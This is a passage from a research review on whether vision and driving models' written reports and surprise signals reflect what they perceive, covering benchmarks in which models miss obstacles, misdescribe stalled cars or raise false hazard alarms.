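A world model trained on video can signal that something unexpected has happened without producing a sentence. Such a signal could in principle warn an overseer even when the written report follows the prior. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested this with V-JEPA, a predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 encoder. V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, but it predicts the encoder's numerical features instead of the pixels. To measure surprise, the researchers had it predict the features of the next frames and compared them with the features of the frames that followed:

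surprise = d(p(E(past frames)), E(next frames))

E is the encoder, p is the predictor and d is a measure of distance. The idea of measuring surprise comes from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the underlying assumption that if a model's predictions reflect real physics, plausible videos should give lower surprise than implausible ones.

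Early results strongly favoured measuring a model's surprise over asking a model to answer in words. IntPhys tests models on pairs of simple simulated videos, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. V-JEPA's surprise score was higher for the impossible video 98% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which had to answer in words, stayed close to chance. V-JEPA's lead was smaller on the GRASP and InfLevel tests, where it scored 66% and 62%. On some physical principles it did no better than an untrained network. These included collisions, which are especially relevant to roads and factories.

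*IntPhys 2* made the scenes more realistic, moved the camera in many of them and hid objects for longer. Nearly all of V-JEPA's advantage disappeared:

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30% | 53.75% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22% | 57.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39% | 55.63% |
| People | – | 96.44% |

The model scores on *IntPhys 2* are the best of several runs, so they somewhat overstate the models' typical performance. Bordes and colleagues suggest that scores fell partly because of the greater demand on short-term memory. V-JEPA 2 still led Gemini 2.5 Flash by about two points, but neither came close to human performance.

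Comparing two matched videos is also easier than monitoring a camera. A live scene has no matching harmless video to compare against, so the system needs a fixed threshold above which it raises an alarm. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested such a threshold with V-JEPA 2 in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They simulated a ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening, and in each setting the ball either stopped at platform level or kept falling. Normally the ball would stop at the platform and fall through the opening, so the other two outcomes are physically impossible.

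On average, V-JEPA 2 gave the higher surprise score to the ball that stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. This was correct over the opening, where stopping was impossible, but only by coincidence. On the platform, where stopping was normal, it scored higher than the impossible event. A threshold set on separate scenes flagged about 69% of the normal videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. If the same pattern held on a road, the system might raise an alarm whenever a car stopped at a red light.

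Things other than physics also affect the score. Hristov and colleagues found that repeating a single frame usually raised it, although nothing happens in a frozen picture, and that changing the colours throughout a clip could lower it. They also trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal features to separate possible from impossible events in *IntPhys 2*, and it was right only 58% of the time. The features contained little usable information about which events were impossible, so a better way of calculating surprise might help only a little. In the speed experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the encoder did contain the answer, but it was missing from the sentence.

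A correct surprise score can have the wrong cause. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible in 150 pairs of videos. They compared surprise at that place with surprise across the whole picture, using a small V-JEPA model partway through training on footage from cameras worn by young children. The two measures disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs. The whole-picture score was right in 66 pairs, but in 19 of those, surprise was no higher at the place where the violation occurred. Disagreement fell to about 11% by the end of training, so the problem may be smaller in fully trained models.

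Another comparison, *The Flip Test* (late 2026), favoured models that answer in words. It used starting frames that look alike but lead to different outcomes. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash could tell many of them apart, although they were imprecise in borderline cases, while the video world models treated them as interchangeable. Those world models generate the continuation as video, so the result doesn't apply directly to V-JEPA. The models also had to predict the outcome before anything had happened, so the test doesn't show whether the two Gemini models would correctly report an event that contradicted their prediction.

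## Driving models faced with an obstacle in their path

A driving model also plans a movement, whereas the models in the video tests only had to judge a clip. Theodoridis and colleagues built *ReactBench-AD* to measure how a model's planned movement changes when an obstacle appears. They also analysed the written reasoning of two of the models.

The test scenes came from two collections of real driving, NAVSIM and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI dataset, with a computer-rendered object added to each: a pedestrian crossing the road, a pedestrian standing still or a stationary car. The object was placed where the vehicle's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the recording, so a vehicle that drove as recorded would hit it. The object appears consistently in the earlier frames and in every camera view that would show it. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow differ from the original,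 so any change in the planned path comes from the object.

The test uses 3,228 NAVSIM scenes and 1,045 PhysicalAI scenes, in which the vehicle travels at 5 to 40 km/h. At the two-second setting, gentle braking is usually enough. A vehicle at a steady 20 km/h covers about 11 metres in two seconds, and to stop within that distance it must decelerate at about 1.4 m/s². Emergency braking on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s². At half a second, even emergency braking could not have prevented the collision in roughly a quarter of the scenes.

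### Measuring a reaction

The main measure, P, is the percentage of plans that are safe for the next four seconds. In the PhysicalAI scenes a plan is safe if it causes no collision for which the vehicle would be at fault. In the NAVSIM scenes, which come with maps, it must also stay on the road. The safety gain is

ΔP = P(y_E; S_E) − P(y_O; S_E)

where S_E is the edited scene, y_E is the plan the model makes when it sees that scene, and y_O is the plan it makes from the original scene. Both plans are scored with the object present, so the second term gives the result for a model that ignores the object.

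Alpamayo 1.5 is an NVIDIA model that writes a short reasoning trace before it plans a path. It was tested on 1,045 PhysicalAI scenes with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. When the pedestrian was not visible to the model, 2.30% of its plans were still safe, for instance because it had planned to drive more slowly than the human driver did. When the pedestrian was visible, 37.99% were safe, and the other 62% would still have led to a collision. The gain is 35.69 percentage points, or about 373 scenes. In scenes where both plans led to a collision, making the pedestrian visible cut the average speed at contact from 21.3 to 12.5 km/h.

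This was the largest gain in the whole test. Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, reacted far more than the other four models, whose gains never exceeded 5.61 points. Two of those four, DriveWAM and SimWAM, build on video generators instead of language models, so learning to predict how a scene will continue did not produce a strong reaction either. AutoVLA barely changed its plan in many scenes. When a pedestrian was crossing, 34.9% of its paths moved by less than 5 centimetres on average. It also wrote the same generic reasoning for every scene, so an overseer would have learned nothing from it.

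The models might fail to react to inserted objects because the objects look artificial. To check this, Theodoridis and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector on the edited images, and it found the object in 99.3% of them. They also took 308 unedited images with a real stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead and tested the three models that use a single camera frame, changing only the speed given as input. When the vehicle was 1.5 seconds away, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although a deceleration of 3 m/s² would have been enough. An artificial appearance therefore can't be the main reason these three models fail to react. The second test did not include the Alpamayo models.

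### People named, stationary cars misdescribed

The trace analysis covers the two Alpamayo models in the PhysicalAI scenes. In scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the great majority of traces mentioned the person and the need to slow down, yield or stop. In scenes with an inserted car, Alpamayo 1.5's traces most often mentioned the need to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Only a minority of each model's traces described the car as stationary.

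| Model and inserted object | Trace recognises that it is standing still | Safe plans, object ignored | Safe plans, object seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, standing pedestrian | 60% | 2.30% | 37.99% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, stationary car | 33% | 1.72% | 27.37% |
| Alpamayo 2, standing pedestrian | 56% | 2.20% | 18.09% |
| Alpamayo 2, stationary car | 24% | 2.01% | 27.18% |

The safety figures are for objects two seconds ahead.

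Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that training may have led the models to expect vehicles ahead to be moving. The error about the stalled car would then be the kind of prior-driven error that premise 1 predicts. But a person standing in a traffic lane is also a rare sight, and the traces rarely omitted one, so rarity alone evidently doesn't make a model overlook a hazard. Unlike a stopped car, a person in the lane is recognisable as a hazard from a single frame.

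The models had some evidence that the car was stationary. They received four frames covering 0.3 seconds. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h gets about 1.7 metres closer to a stationary car, so a car now 11 metres from the camera looks about 15% larger than in the first frame. Interpreting this change correctly is harder than recognising a pedestrian, so weak motion perception could explain part of the error. *ReactBench-AD* has no inserted moving car for comparison. If the models had correctly reported such cars as "moving" at a high rate, the case for a prior would have been stronger.

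In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of appearance. In a simulator, they placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead of Alpamayo 1.5, either in line with the lane or turned sideways across it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0% when the vehicle was sideways. The vehicle was in the way both times, but it looked out of place only when sideways. A sideways vehicle also fills more of the lane, so the test doesn't prove that the expectation of moving traffic caused the difference. The result does fit the pattern in *CAVE*, where models had more trouble with modest departures from the usual scene than with striking ones.

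The table also shows that a more accurate report doesn't always come with a safer plan. Alpamayo 2 recognised the standing pedestrian as standing more than twice as often as it recognised the car as stationary, but it planned safely around the car more often. The two Alpamayo models recognised the standing pedestrian at similar rates, but Alpamayo 1.5 slowed down much more. By the last half second of the plan, it was 13.0 km/h slower than it would have been without the pedestrian, while Alpamayo 2 was only 7.7 km/h slower.

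### Why a correct trace may not stop the vehicle

The design of the Alpamayo models allows this. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the language model processes the images, the vehicle's recent motion and a prompt, then writes the trace. A separate component, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into accelerations and curvatures. At every layer, it can use the language model's stored states for the whole sequence, so information from the images can affect the path without passing through the written trace.

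Theodoridis and colleagues swapped the traces between the original and edited scenes to measure how much the words matter. Most of the safety benefit came from seeing the object, and a trace that warned of a pedestrian or car absent from the images helped less. But when the object was visible, plans were safer with the trace written for the edited scene than with the one written for the original. A report that wrongly treats a stopped car as moving traffic can therefore make the plan worse.

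They also replaced the model's own trace with a fixed one ordering an immediate full stop because of the obstacle. This raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 6.9 to 15.3 points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still ended in collision. For Alpamayo 2, none of the fixed traces changed the share by more than 2.6 points. Correcting the report would therefore have prevented only a minority of these collisions.

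Alpamayo 2's weak response to the fixed traces fits a further test on 300 unedited scenes, where both models used their traces but Alpamayo 2 depended on them less than Alpamayo 1.5 did. Hiding the trace from the action expert moved Alpamayo 2's path by 0.55 metres on average, less than the 0.69 metres caused by changing only the random noise. For Alpamayo 1.5, hiding the trace moved the path by 0.89 metres, and changing the noise moved it by 0.68 metres.

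To find what determines the path instead, Cercola and colleagues removed one of Alpamayo 1.5's inputs at a time in 120 real driving clips. Removing the vehicle's recent motion changed how far the model planned to drive about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the trace changed it least. The cameras mattered much more for steering. When planning speed, the model seems largely to continue at the vehicle's current speed.

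A second piece of their evidence, from 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, is less convincing than it looks because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, which the vehicle had no need to brake for. The planned distance rose with the vehicle's own speed (correlation 0.645) and was unrelated to the distance of the object (0.009), but a good driver's plans might show much the same pattern.

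The matched simulator scenes are a better test because the two versions of each scene differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane. With the obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, 58.1% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans ran into it. Yet given one scene with an obstacle and one without, a simple classifier using the model's visual representation would rank them correctly 99.8% of the time. At 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

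This classifier only had to tell an obstacle from an empty road. In a second simulator, built from recordings of real streets, the researchers' detectors had more trouble telling stopped vehicles from moving ones than telling vehicles from empty road. The near-perfect score is good evidence that the model registered an object in its path, but not that it registered the object as stationary, so perception may still explain part of the failure with the stalled car.

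*ReactBench-AD* scores one plan per scene, while a real vehicle replans many times a second and could correct a weak first reaction. Cercola and colleagues tested this in the second simulator by freezing a vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes and letting Alpamayo 1.5 replan as it approached. Front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, although braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² at the relevant moments would have been enough to avoid them. In a stricter version, the car ahead drove along its recorded path and then stopped at a point along it. In the 24 scenes where Alpamayo had to brake, it slowed by about 2 m/s and hit the stopped car in 13, but it never hit the car when the car drove on.

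So the failure persists when the model can keep replanning, at least in simulation. The same model can brake, however, when its planning is corrected. Cercola and colleagues left its weights unchanged and added a correction at each refinement step that pushed the path not to extend past a safe stopping point. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, the share of plans that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and collisions with the stopped car fell from 13 to none. All the remaining failures in the first test occurred at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop.

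Reading the obstacle's position from the model's own visual representation worked nearly as well at new locations in the same simulator, where it cut the share from 65.0% to 11.7%. The detectors did not work in the second simulator without retraining, and even after retraining they could not reliably pick out the stopped cars. The reasoning trace was a weaker trigger for the correction. In a separate test set, it included a call for caution in 55% of the hazard cases, but also, wrongly, in 15% of the ordinary cases.

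Senna, an older driving model, also often mentioned the stopped vehicle in its text, but it chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without the vehicle.

### Reports of vehicles that were not there

Not every driving model reports people as reliably as the Alpamayo models. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven models in the CARLA simulator on 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one had a familiar situation and the other an unfamiliar variant of it. One model, SimLingo, can describe its actions in words. When a small group of pedestrians walked along its lane, it collided in 87% of runs and often described following a car or cyclist that didn't exist.

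Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the invented vehicle to overfitting to the language used in training. If they are right, it is a clearer example of a prior-driven report than the stalled car, because the model replaced one kind of road user with another. SimLingo planned to slow down, as a driver would behind a cyclist, so the report and the plan reflected the same mistaken expectation. The researchers give no rate for these false reports, and SimLingo is a small model that uses a single camera. Still, the Alpamayo results on pedestrians don't apply to every model that both drives and writes.

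Other results in *Fail2Drive* show the same default in models that don't use language. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, detected a vehicle blocking the whole road and still planned to drive at full speed. PlanT 2.0 needs no perception because the simulator gives it the exact position of every object, but its score fell by 69.5% when obstacles blocked the whole road. It had learned how to pass the obstacles in its training data, none of which required it to stop and wait. TransFuser++ and another model, HiP-AD, often marked cars parked at odd angles as if they stood in the usual position. Scores fell noticeably in these scenes, but TransFuser++ sometimes still avoided the car.

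The models coped much better when the object looked unfamiliar but the right response was familiar, such as slowing for an animal that crossed the road like a pedestrian, than when the situation called for behaviour that was rare in training. For the four strongest models, the combined score fell by 7.2% on average in the first kind of scene and 53.6% in the second.

Generating text can affect how a model drives. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo with and without its written output on 220 simulated routes. The text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. Adding a small component that decided when to generate text raised the success rate to 76.2%, compared with about 67% with text at nearly every step and 70% with none. Ling and colleagues did not check whether the texts that made driving worse were false, so these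 figures don't show how much harm wrong reports cause.

Language can be more useful when training ties it closely to control. In *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a reasoning trace and a detailed driving instruction, and a second model turns the instruction into a path. The training instructions describe what the recorded vehicle actually did, such as how sharply it braked. This system beat earlier ones by 8.04 points in driving score on 11 types of rare scenario. But the second model receives only the instruction, not the trace, so a scene description in the trace, true or false, can affect the path only through the instruction. The scenarios come from a benchmark that, as Gerstenecker and colleagues point out, largely reuses situations from training, so the gain is weak evidence about how the system handles hazards absent from its training.

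### Higher driving scores and weaker reactions

If the models can detect obstacles and can brake, their training may keep them from braking when they detect one. Theodoridis and colleagues compared checkpoints of ReCogDrive, a driving model whose developers had released one after each training stage. The first stage taught its vision-language model about driving, the second taught it to imitate human drivers, and the third rewarded it for scoring well on ordinary driving.

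| After this training stage | Ordinary driving score | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving knowledge | 84.1 | 4.99 points | 10.39 points |
| Imitation | 86.5 | 1.36 points | 4.88 points |
| Rewards | 90.8 | 0.62 points | 3.29 points |

The gains are for objects two seconds ahead and speeds below 20 km/h. As the model got better at ordinary driving, it reacted less to obstacles. The largest drop came between the first two stages, but the component that produces the path also changed between them, so training on ordinary driving may not explain the whole drop. Between SimWAM's two stages, the gain for cars likewise fell from 6.13 to 4.14 points as the driving score rose from 90.3 to 91.9. A developer choosing between versions by driving score would have picked the less reactive one each time. Like accuracy over 100,000 scenes, the driving score gives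 too little weight to rare cases.

The remedy was short. More reward training on the edited scenes would have taught ReCogDrive little, because it can only reinforce behaviour the model already tries. Even when the researchers sampled 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, only 1.3% of the scenes yielded a safe plan that the training would have reinforced. They therefore constructed the right answer themselves. They kept the recorded path but changed the speed along it, with a constant deceleration of

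a = min(v₀² / (2Δs), 8 m/s²)

where v₀ is the vehicle's speed and Δs is the distance to a point 1 metre before the object. At 20 km/h with 10 metres to that point, this gives about 1.5 m/s².

A third of the training examples had an object in the path. Another third had the same kinds of object beside the path, so that the model would not learn to brake for anything that looked inserted. The final third were ordinary scenes. Starting from the imitation version, the researchers trained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, for 276 steps. The average safety gain rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the ordinary driving score fell from 86.2 to 86.0. On the original scenes, the retrained model shortened its planned distance by a fifth or more in only 0.9% of cases, so it had not just become overcautious in general.

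It also braked for obstacles it had not seen in this training. With standing animals such as a camel or a sheep in the path, the gain rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. On unedited images with a real stationary vehicle ahead, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, which still left nearly half unsafe. Since the vision-language part stayed frozen, it must already have contained enough information to tell many blocked paths from clear ones. The tests covered only single plans, without letting the vehicle drive on and replan.

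ReCogDrive writes no reasoning traces in this test, so the experiment doesn't show how such training would affect reports. If a developer trained only the action expert of an Alpamayo model in this way, the part that writes the trace would not change. The vehicle might then stop for the broken-down car while the model still wrote that it should keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Stopping would be much safer, but an operator who compared the trace with the vehicle's movement would find a mismatch.

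*ReactBench-AD* covers three main types of object and a single situation, a close obstacle directly ahead at no more than 40 km/h. It doesn't include cyclists, debris or vehicles that cut in, and it provides little evidence about motorway speeds, where a vehicle has to react from much farther away.

### Hazards that are not yet visible

The obstacle was in view in all of these tests, but drivers also respond to hazards they can't see. A driver slows down beside a parked bus, for example, because somebody might step out from behind it. The report "parked bus ahead" matches the picture but leaves out this danger, which a model can infer only from prior knowledge that a bus can hide a person. A model can miss such hazards because its expectations are too weak or too general.

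Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *BD-HazardVLM*, tested this with 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh. Student annotators labelled 404 as showing a latent hazard, one that might develop, such as a pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle. They labelled 41 as showing an immediate hazard and 55 as showing no major hazard. Three small open vision-language models had to report whether there was a hazard, its type, timing and severity, and what the driver should do.

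The models detected hazards with an accuracy of 88.0% to 89.2%, but always answering "hazard" would have scored 89.0%. They classified the timing correctly in 12.4%, 9.2% and 1.6% of cases, while always answering "latent" would have scored 80.8%. MiniCPM-V-4.6, the weakest on timing, answered "immediate" or both "immediate" and "latent" for every scene, including those without a hazard. On timing, the models leaned toward urgency, which is the opposite of what the argument about rare hazards predicts.

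Two of the models, by contrast, underrated the severity of dangerous scenes. InternVL3-8B had the best overall accuracy, 61.2%, but recognised none of the 58 high-severity scenes, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised about 5% of them. Both mostly answered "medium". In one photograph, a pedestrian was in immediate and serious danger, but all three models focused on a rickshaw and rated the scene as medium. An operator who sorted alerts by these severity ratings would have found the most dangerous scenes in the middle of the list.

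On hazard type, Qwen looks more like it was defaulting to a typical answer. It named a rickshaw or its motorised equivalent as the main hazard in 426 photographs, while the annotators did so in only 205. Its accuracy on type was 38.2%, slightly below the 41.0% it would have scored by giving that answer every time. The prompt given to the models described the scenes as mixed traffic in Bangladesh, which may have made that answer more likely.

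These labels are less certain than the position of an inserted car. One student labelled each photograph and two members of the team reviewed the labels, but nobody measured how often independent annotators would agree. Whether a risk is latent or immediate can depend on speed and movement, which a still photograph doesn't show. The very low timing scores may therefore partly reflect different interpretations of "latent" and "immediate". The missed high-severity scenes are harder to explain that way, though larger models might do better on them.

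## Missed dangers and false alarms

Models miss nearly everything unusual in some tests on surveillance footage, building sites and emergencies, and warn about nearly everything in others. The small models that judged photographs of roads in Bangladesh also called far too many hazards immediate. These false alarms don't fit the argument about rare hazards, which implies that a model should describe the ordinary scene and leave out the danger.

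### Surveillance clips reported as normal

The clearest evidence of a model missing anomalies more than raising false alarms comes from surveillance. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut the test videos of two collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one to three seconds. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, whether each clip showed anything anomalous, and tried 13 general instructions of different lengths. On ShanghaiTech, the model found between 0.7% and 18% of the anomalous clips, depending on the instruction and the clip length. Of the clips it flagged, 82–100% were anomalous.

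Longer instructions were no better than short ones. A list of the kinds of anomaly in the collection, such as fighting, raised the best recall to 53%, and 81% of the flagged clips were still anomalous. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model often detected the events but that its confidence was too low to label them anomalous.

The general instructions may also have left unclear what counts as an anomaly. Yao and colleagues note that running is normal in a park but suspicious in a restricted area. A clip of a few seconds may not show which rule applies, so some of the misses may be disagreements about definitions rather than overlooked dangers. The list helped less on CHAD, although that footage is sharper. The best recall there was 16% without the list and 34% with it. A stronger model might do better on both.

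A model may also fail to report a danger because it did not detect the relevant object. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of unsafe actions in the home, reports that in scenes with minor risks the rate of such omissions was 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 48.0% for GPT-5.1. In these cases, a list of possible dangers would help only if it made the model examine the scene more closely.

Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* that longer reasoning strengthens a model's bias toward "normal", because the model focuses its steps on the innocent parts of the scene. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos with 13 kinds of crime. When the model reasoned step by step, its F1 score for naming the kind of crime fell from 48.3% to 34.4%, which fits their explanation. But its F1 score for telling normal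 videos from abnormal ones rose slightly, from 40.3% to 41.6%. Because F1 combines misses with false alarms, neither change shows that the answers moved toward "normal".

The paper's own method ends the reasoning with questions that look for crime. Its best version scored 52.1% at telling normal from abnormal, but another reasoning method without those questions scored 51.7%. Footage quality mattered more. On a separate set of clearer videos, the model scored 78.9% with no reasoning method at all. The two sets contain different events, but blurred footage gives weaker evidence, so the model relies more on its default answer.

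Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model more likely to report hazards. In their test with separate labels for hazards and anomalies, Indukuri and colleagues first told the model to look for anything that could cause immediate harm. All six models found a larger share of the hazards this way than when they were given all the instructions at once. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share rose from 89% to 96%. What a model is told to look for probably matters more than the number of steps.

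### A worker near an excavator, or far from it

On building sites, models tend to err in the opposite direction. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested whether two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, could distinguish a worker endangered by an excavator from one standing well clear of it. Zhou used editing software to remove every worker from real site photographs, then made two versions of each scene by pasting the same worker back in, either close to the machine or far away on roughly the same strip of ground. After checking the results by hand, Zhou kept 355 pairs. The models had to answer either "hazard" or "safe", based on whether the worker was close enough to the excavator's working zone for a hazard to exist.

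Qwen labeled 84.5% of the near scenes hazardous, but also 74% of the far ones. It labeled both scenes correctly in only 47 of the 355 pairs. InternVL labeled all 710 pictures hazardous.

To see why, Zhou split each model's score into parts:

S = b + Δ × r + ε

S is the logarithm of the odds the model gives to "hazard" over "safe", so the model answers "hazard" when S is above zero. The variable r is 0 when the worker is far away and 1 when the worker is near. The offset b is the average S for the far scenes, Δ is the average change in S when the same worker moves close, and ε is the remaining variation.

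Qwen had an offset (b) of 0.68 and a distance effect (Δ) of 0.62. Its odds in favour of "hazard" were about 2 to 1 for an average far scene and rose to about 3.7 to 1 when the worker was close. The model responded to distance in the right direction, but it wrongly favoured "hazard" in far scenes. InternVL had an offset of 8.03 and a distance effect of 1.03, so its odds in favour of "hazard" were about 3,000 to 1 even when the worker was far away.

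Qwen warned only a little less often when the worker stood farther from the excavator. Among far scenes, it called 77.5% hazardous in the quarter where the worker stood closest and 66.3% in the quarter where the worker stood farthest, many machine lengths away. A model might also warn too often because it takes into account that missing a fatal hazard is far worse than raising a false alarm, but its warnings should still become much rarer with distance.

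The models' internal states contained more information about distance than their scores did. Given one near and one far picture, a classifier that read Qwen's internal state would rank them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen's own score. For InternVL, the figures were 91% and 63%.

Zhou then showed the models the same scenes with no worker in them, to find out where the offset came from.

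| Scene | Qwen: answers "hazard" | Qwen: average score | InternVL: answers "hazard" | InternVL: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11% | −0.79 | 100% | 4.77 |
| Worker far away | 76% | 0.68 | 100% | 8.03 |
| Worker near | 85% | 1.30 | 100% | 9.06 |

The percentages are based on the models' written answers, so Qwen's figure for far scenes is 76% rather than the 74% calculated from its scores. Adding a distant worker to a scene raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as then moving that worker into the danger zone did. Zhou concludes that Qwen responds mainly to the presence of both a worker and an excavator, whatever the distance between them.

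This explanation fits InternVL less well. Adding a worker raised its score 3.2 times as much as moving the worker did, but its answer was already "hazard" for every scene without a worker. Its answer was also "hazard" for 92% of unedited photographs with only an excavator and 52% of those with only a worker. A building site and a question about hazards seem to have been nearly enough to produce that answer.

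Qwen's warnings also conflicted with its other answers. When Zhou asked whether a worker was visible, Qwen's answer was yes for only 55% of the far scenes, yet it classified 76% of them as hazardous. In at least a fifth of the far scenes, it therefore warned of danger to a worker it did not identify as visible.

The lean toward "hazard" doesn't match how often such scenes are dangerous. In the collection Zhou used, safety annotators had marked only about one in ten photographs showing both a worker and an excavator as violations of the rule on keeping clear of the machine. A model that followed this base rate would have leaned toward "safe". These tests did not show the tendency suggested earlier, for a model to report a safe distance because workers usually stand clear.

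Qwen did even worse on real photographs. Zhou tested it on all 70 that showed a violation of the rule and 70 that did not, each showing a worker and an excavator. Qwen flagged 65 of the violations and 62 of the harmless scenes. The distance classifier, trained on the edited pictures, did no better than chance on these photographs. The claim that the model encodes the distance but does not use it therefore rests on the edited pairs, where a single worker stands in full view. In a crowded photograph, usable information about distance may also be missing.

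### Correcting the score

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the system warns, but the system will then miss more hazards. Zhou looked for a correction that would improve on this trade-off. Switching off single neurons or groups of attention heads (the parts of the model that pass information between words and image patches) did not do so. The bias seems to be spread throughout the model.

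One method partly worked. When a classifier applied to Qwen's internal state indicated that the worker was far away, Zhou shifted that state in a direction associated with fewer warnings. Before any correction, Qwen recognised 86% of the near scenes as hazardous and 22% of the far ones as safe. Raising the warning threshold alone increased the share of far scenes recognised as safe to 36%, but reduced the share of near scenes recognised as hazardous to 78%. With the correction, Qwen recognised 58% of the far scenes as safe and the same 78% of the near scenes as hazardous.

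Applying the same shift to every picture did little better than raising the threshold, so most of the benefit came from using the distance information. The classifier alone was more accurate than the corrected model, which suggests that measuring distance separately might be simpler than correcting the model's answer. No version of the correction changed any of InternVL's answers. The classifier also failed on unedited photographs, so the method isn't ready for a real site.

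### Harmless scenes that resemble emergencies

False alarms occur across many models and kinds of scene. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested 17 models on 100 pairs of generated images. Each pair showed an emergency and a harmless scene that resembled it, such as a person who needed resuscitation and a class practising on a mannequin. When asked whether each scene looked dangerous or safe, the models recognised 70–100% of the emergencies but also called 31–96% of the harmless scenes dangerous.

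High recall can be almost meaningless in such a test. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model found every emergency, but it called about 196 of the 200 images dangerous. InternVL3-8B was more discriminating, finding 80% of the emergencies and misjudging 31% of the harmless scenes. GPT-4o found 98% of the emergencies and, judging by its precision, misjudged about 54% of the harmless scenes. The newest of these models date from 2025.

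Choi and colleagues also tested four models on 25 pairs of real photographs. The models found 88–100% of the emergencies but, judging from their precision, raised false alarms on 44–76% of the harmless scenes. The exact rates are uncertain with so few pairs, but the tendency toward false alarms is too strong to be explained by generated images alone.

In this test, the harmless picture is usually the atypical one. Someone pressing on the chest of a person on the floor is normally responding to an emergency, and flames behind a window normally mean a fire. A model that reports an emergency in a harmless version of these scenes is relying on what is typical, as is a model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog. People make the same mistake. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul responded to apparent fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on screens.

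All 17 models misjudged the same seven harmless images. Choi and colleagues' examples include a flood on a poster and a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen. The models recognised the flood and the storm but not that each was only a picture within the scene.

Choi and colleagues classified 88–98% of the errors as exaggerations, in which the model identified the contents of the picture but overstated the risk. One model warned that a child's shirt could cause choking. The question may have led the model to look for something that could go wrong. An association between shirts and danger is an unlikely explanation, because shirts aren't typical of emergencies.

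Choi and colleagues suggest two further causes, which they did not test: training images in which signs of danger mostly accompany real danger, and safety training that penalises a missed danger more than a false alarm. They did test an instruction to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. In all four models tested, it reduced false alarms but also made the models miss more emergencies.

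### One model, two defaults

Three of these studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Domingos and colleagues describe it as biased toward normality. Zhou found that it classified three quarters of the distant workers as endangered. Choi and colleagues found that it recognised 88% of the emergencies but, judging by its precision, mistook about 71% of the harmless scenes for emergencies. A model's tendency to miss dangers or raise false alarms is therefore not fixed.

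The studies differ in their pictures as well as their questions, so comparing them can't show which matters more. But changing only the wording of the question has a large effect, as with the list of anomalies for the surveillance clips and the warnings in *LADBench*. Indukuri and colleagues reused the images from *Better Safe Than Sorry?* but defined "hazard" and "anomaly" and asked for a separate decision on each. Their models were significantly more accurate on average than when they had to choose between dangerous and safe. The definitions may have helped as much as the separate decisions did.

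Describing a danger in the question can help a model avoid false alarms. When Zhou blanked out the words for the worker and the excavator but left the picture unchanged, Qwen classified every far scene as hazardous, and its scores for near and far scenes became almost the same. The description had been helping the model take distance into account. Questions in normal use don't have blanked-out words, but the result suggests that a vague request for a safety verdict could produce more false alarms than a precise one.

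A model can also learn a default answer from the questions people usually ask. Clinicians tend to ask about a finding when they have some reason to expect it. In one test using PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays, the correct answer to 81% of the yes-or-no questions was "yes". *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used these questions to test five versions of two medical models, rewording each question several times and also asking it with no image.

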